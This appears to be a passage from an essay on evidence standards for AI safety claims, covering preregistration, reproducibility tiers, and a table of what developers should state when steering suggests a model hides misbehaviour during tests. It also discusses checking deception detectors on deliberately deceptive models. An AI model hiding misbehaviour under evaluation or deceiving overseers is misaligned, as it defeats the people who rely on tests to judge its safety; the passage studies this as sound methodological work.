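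This is good evidence that registered reports get negative results published, but not that their positive results are more reliable. Part of the gap arises because many registered reports are replications of doubtful findings. There is little direct evidence on reliability. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported that new findings replicated very well when laboratories used rigorous practices, including preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper the next year, partly because the paper had misdescribed its preregistration.

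Interpretability researchers may need preregistration less than psychologists do. A psychologist cannot easily repeat a study on 1,000 new people, but anyone with an open model can test a prediction on new prompts in an afternoon, and if it holds, it is convincing whether or not anyone registered it. Researchers can also build a network in which the claimed mechanism cannot exist, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. These advantages mostly disappear with closed models, where a dated plan would at least show how many vectors and strengths a developer meant to try before picking out the largest effect.

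### What a safety claim should state

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the conference set tiers of reproducibility for claims about the safety of the most advanced models. This is meant to let others examine claims early, which should leave fewer to refute later. The proposal is for conference papers, but a developer could meet much the same standard in a system card by stating a few things whenever a safety claim rests on an internal finding. The right-hand column applies them to a claim that steering revealed misbehaviour that a model hides during tests.

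| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim it is | Whether the vector predicts that a prompt is a test, changes behaviour, or carries the model's own recognition of the test |
| How wide the search was | Every vector and strength tried, with all the results |
| Which controls it passed | How many unrelated sentence pairs the researchers tried, and the effect of each |
| Which rival explanations remain | The vector may reduce suspicion in general |
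| What simpler evidence shows | What a careful reader would conclude from the transcripts alone |
| Who could check it | Which steps outsiders can repeat on an open model, and which only the developer can run |
| What depends on it | Whether the release decision would change if the finding were wrong |

The last row determines how strict the others need to be. Barez and colleagues consider judging a model's safety an inappropriate use of probes. This rule is too strict if a probe's result only prompts further tests, but sensible if a developer would release a model because the probe found nothing.

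Null controls guard mainly against false positives, so reassuring findings need an additional check. A developer who reports no sign of deception should also show that the method can detect deception when it is present, for example in a model that researchers have trained to deceive. If the method misses deception there, finding none in the real model is very weak evidence that the model is not deceptive. Some doubt remains even if the method passes this test, since deliberately trained deception may be easier to find.
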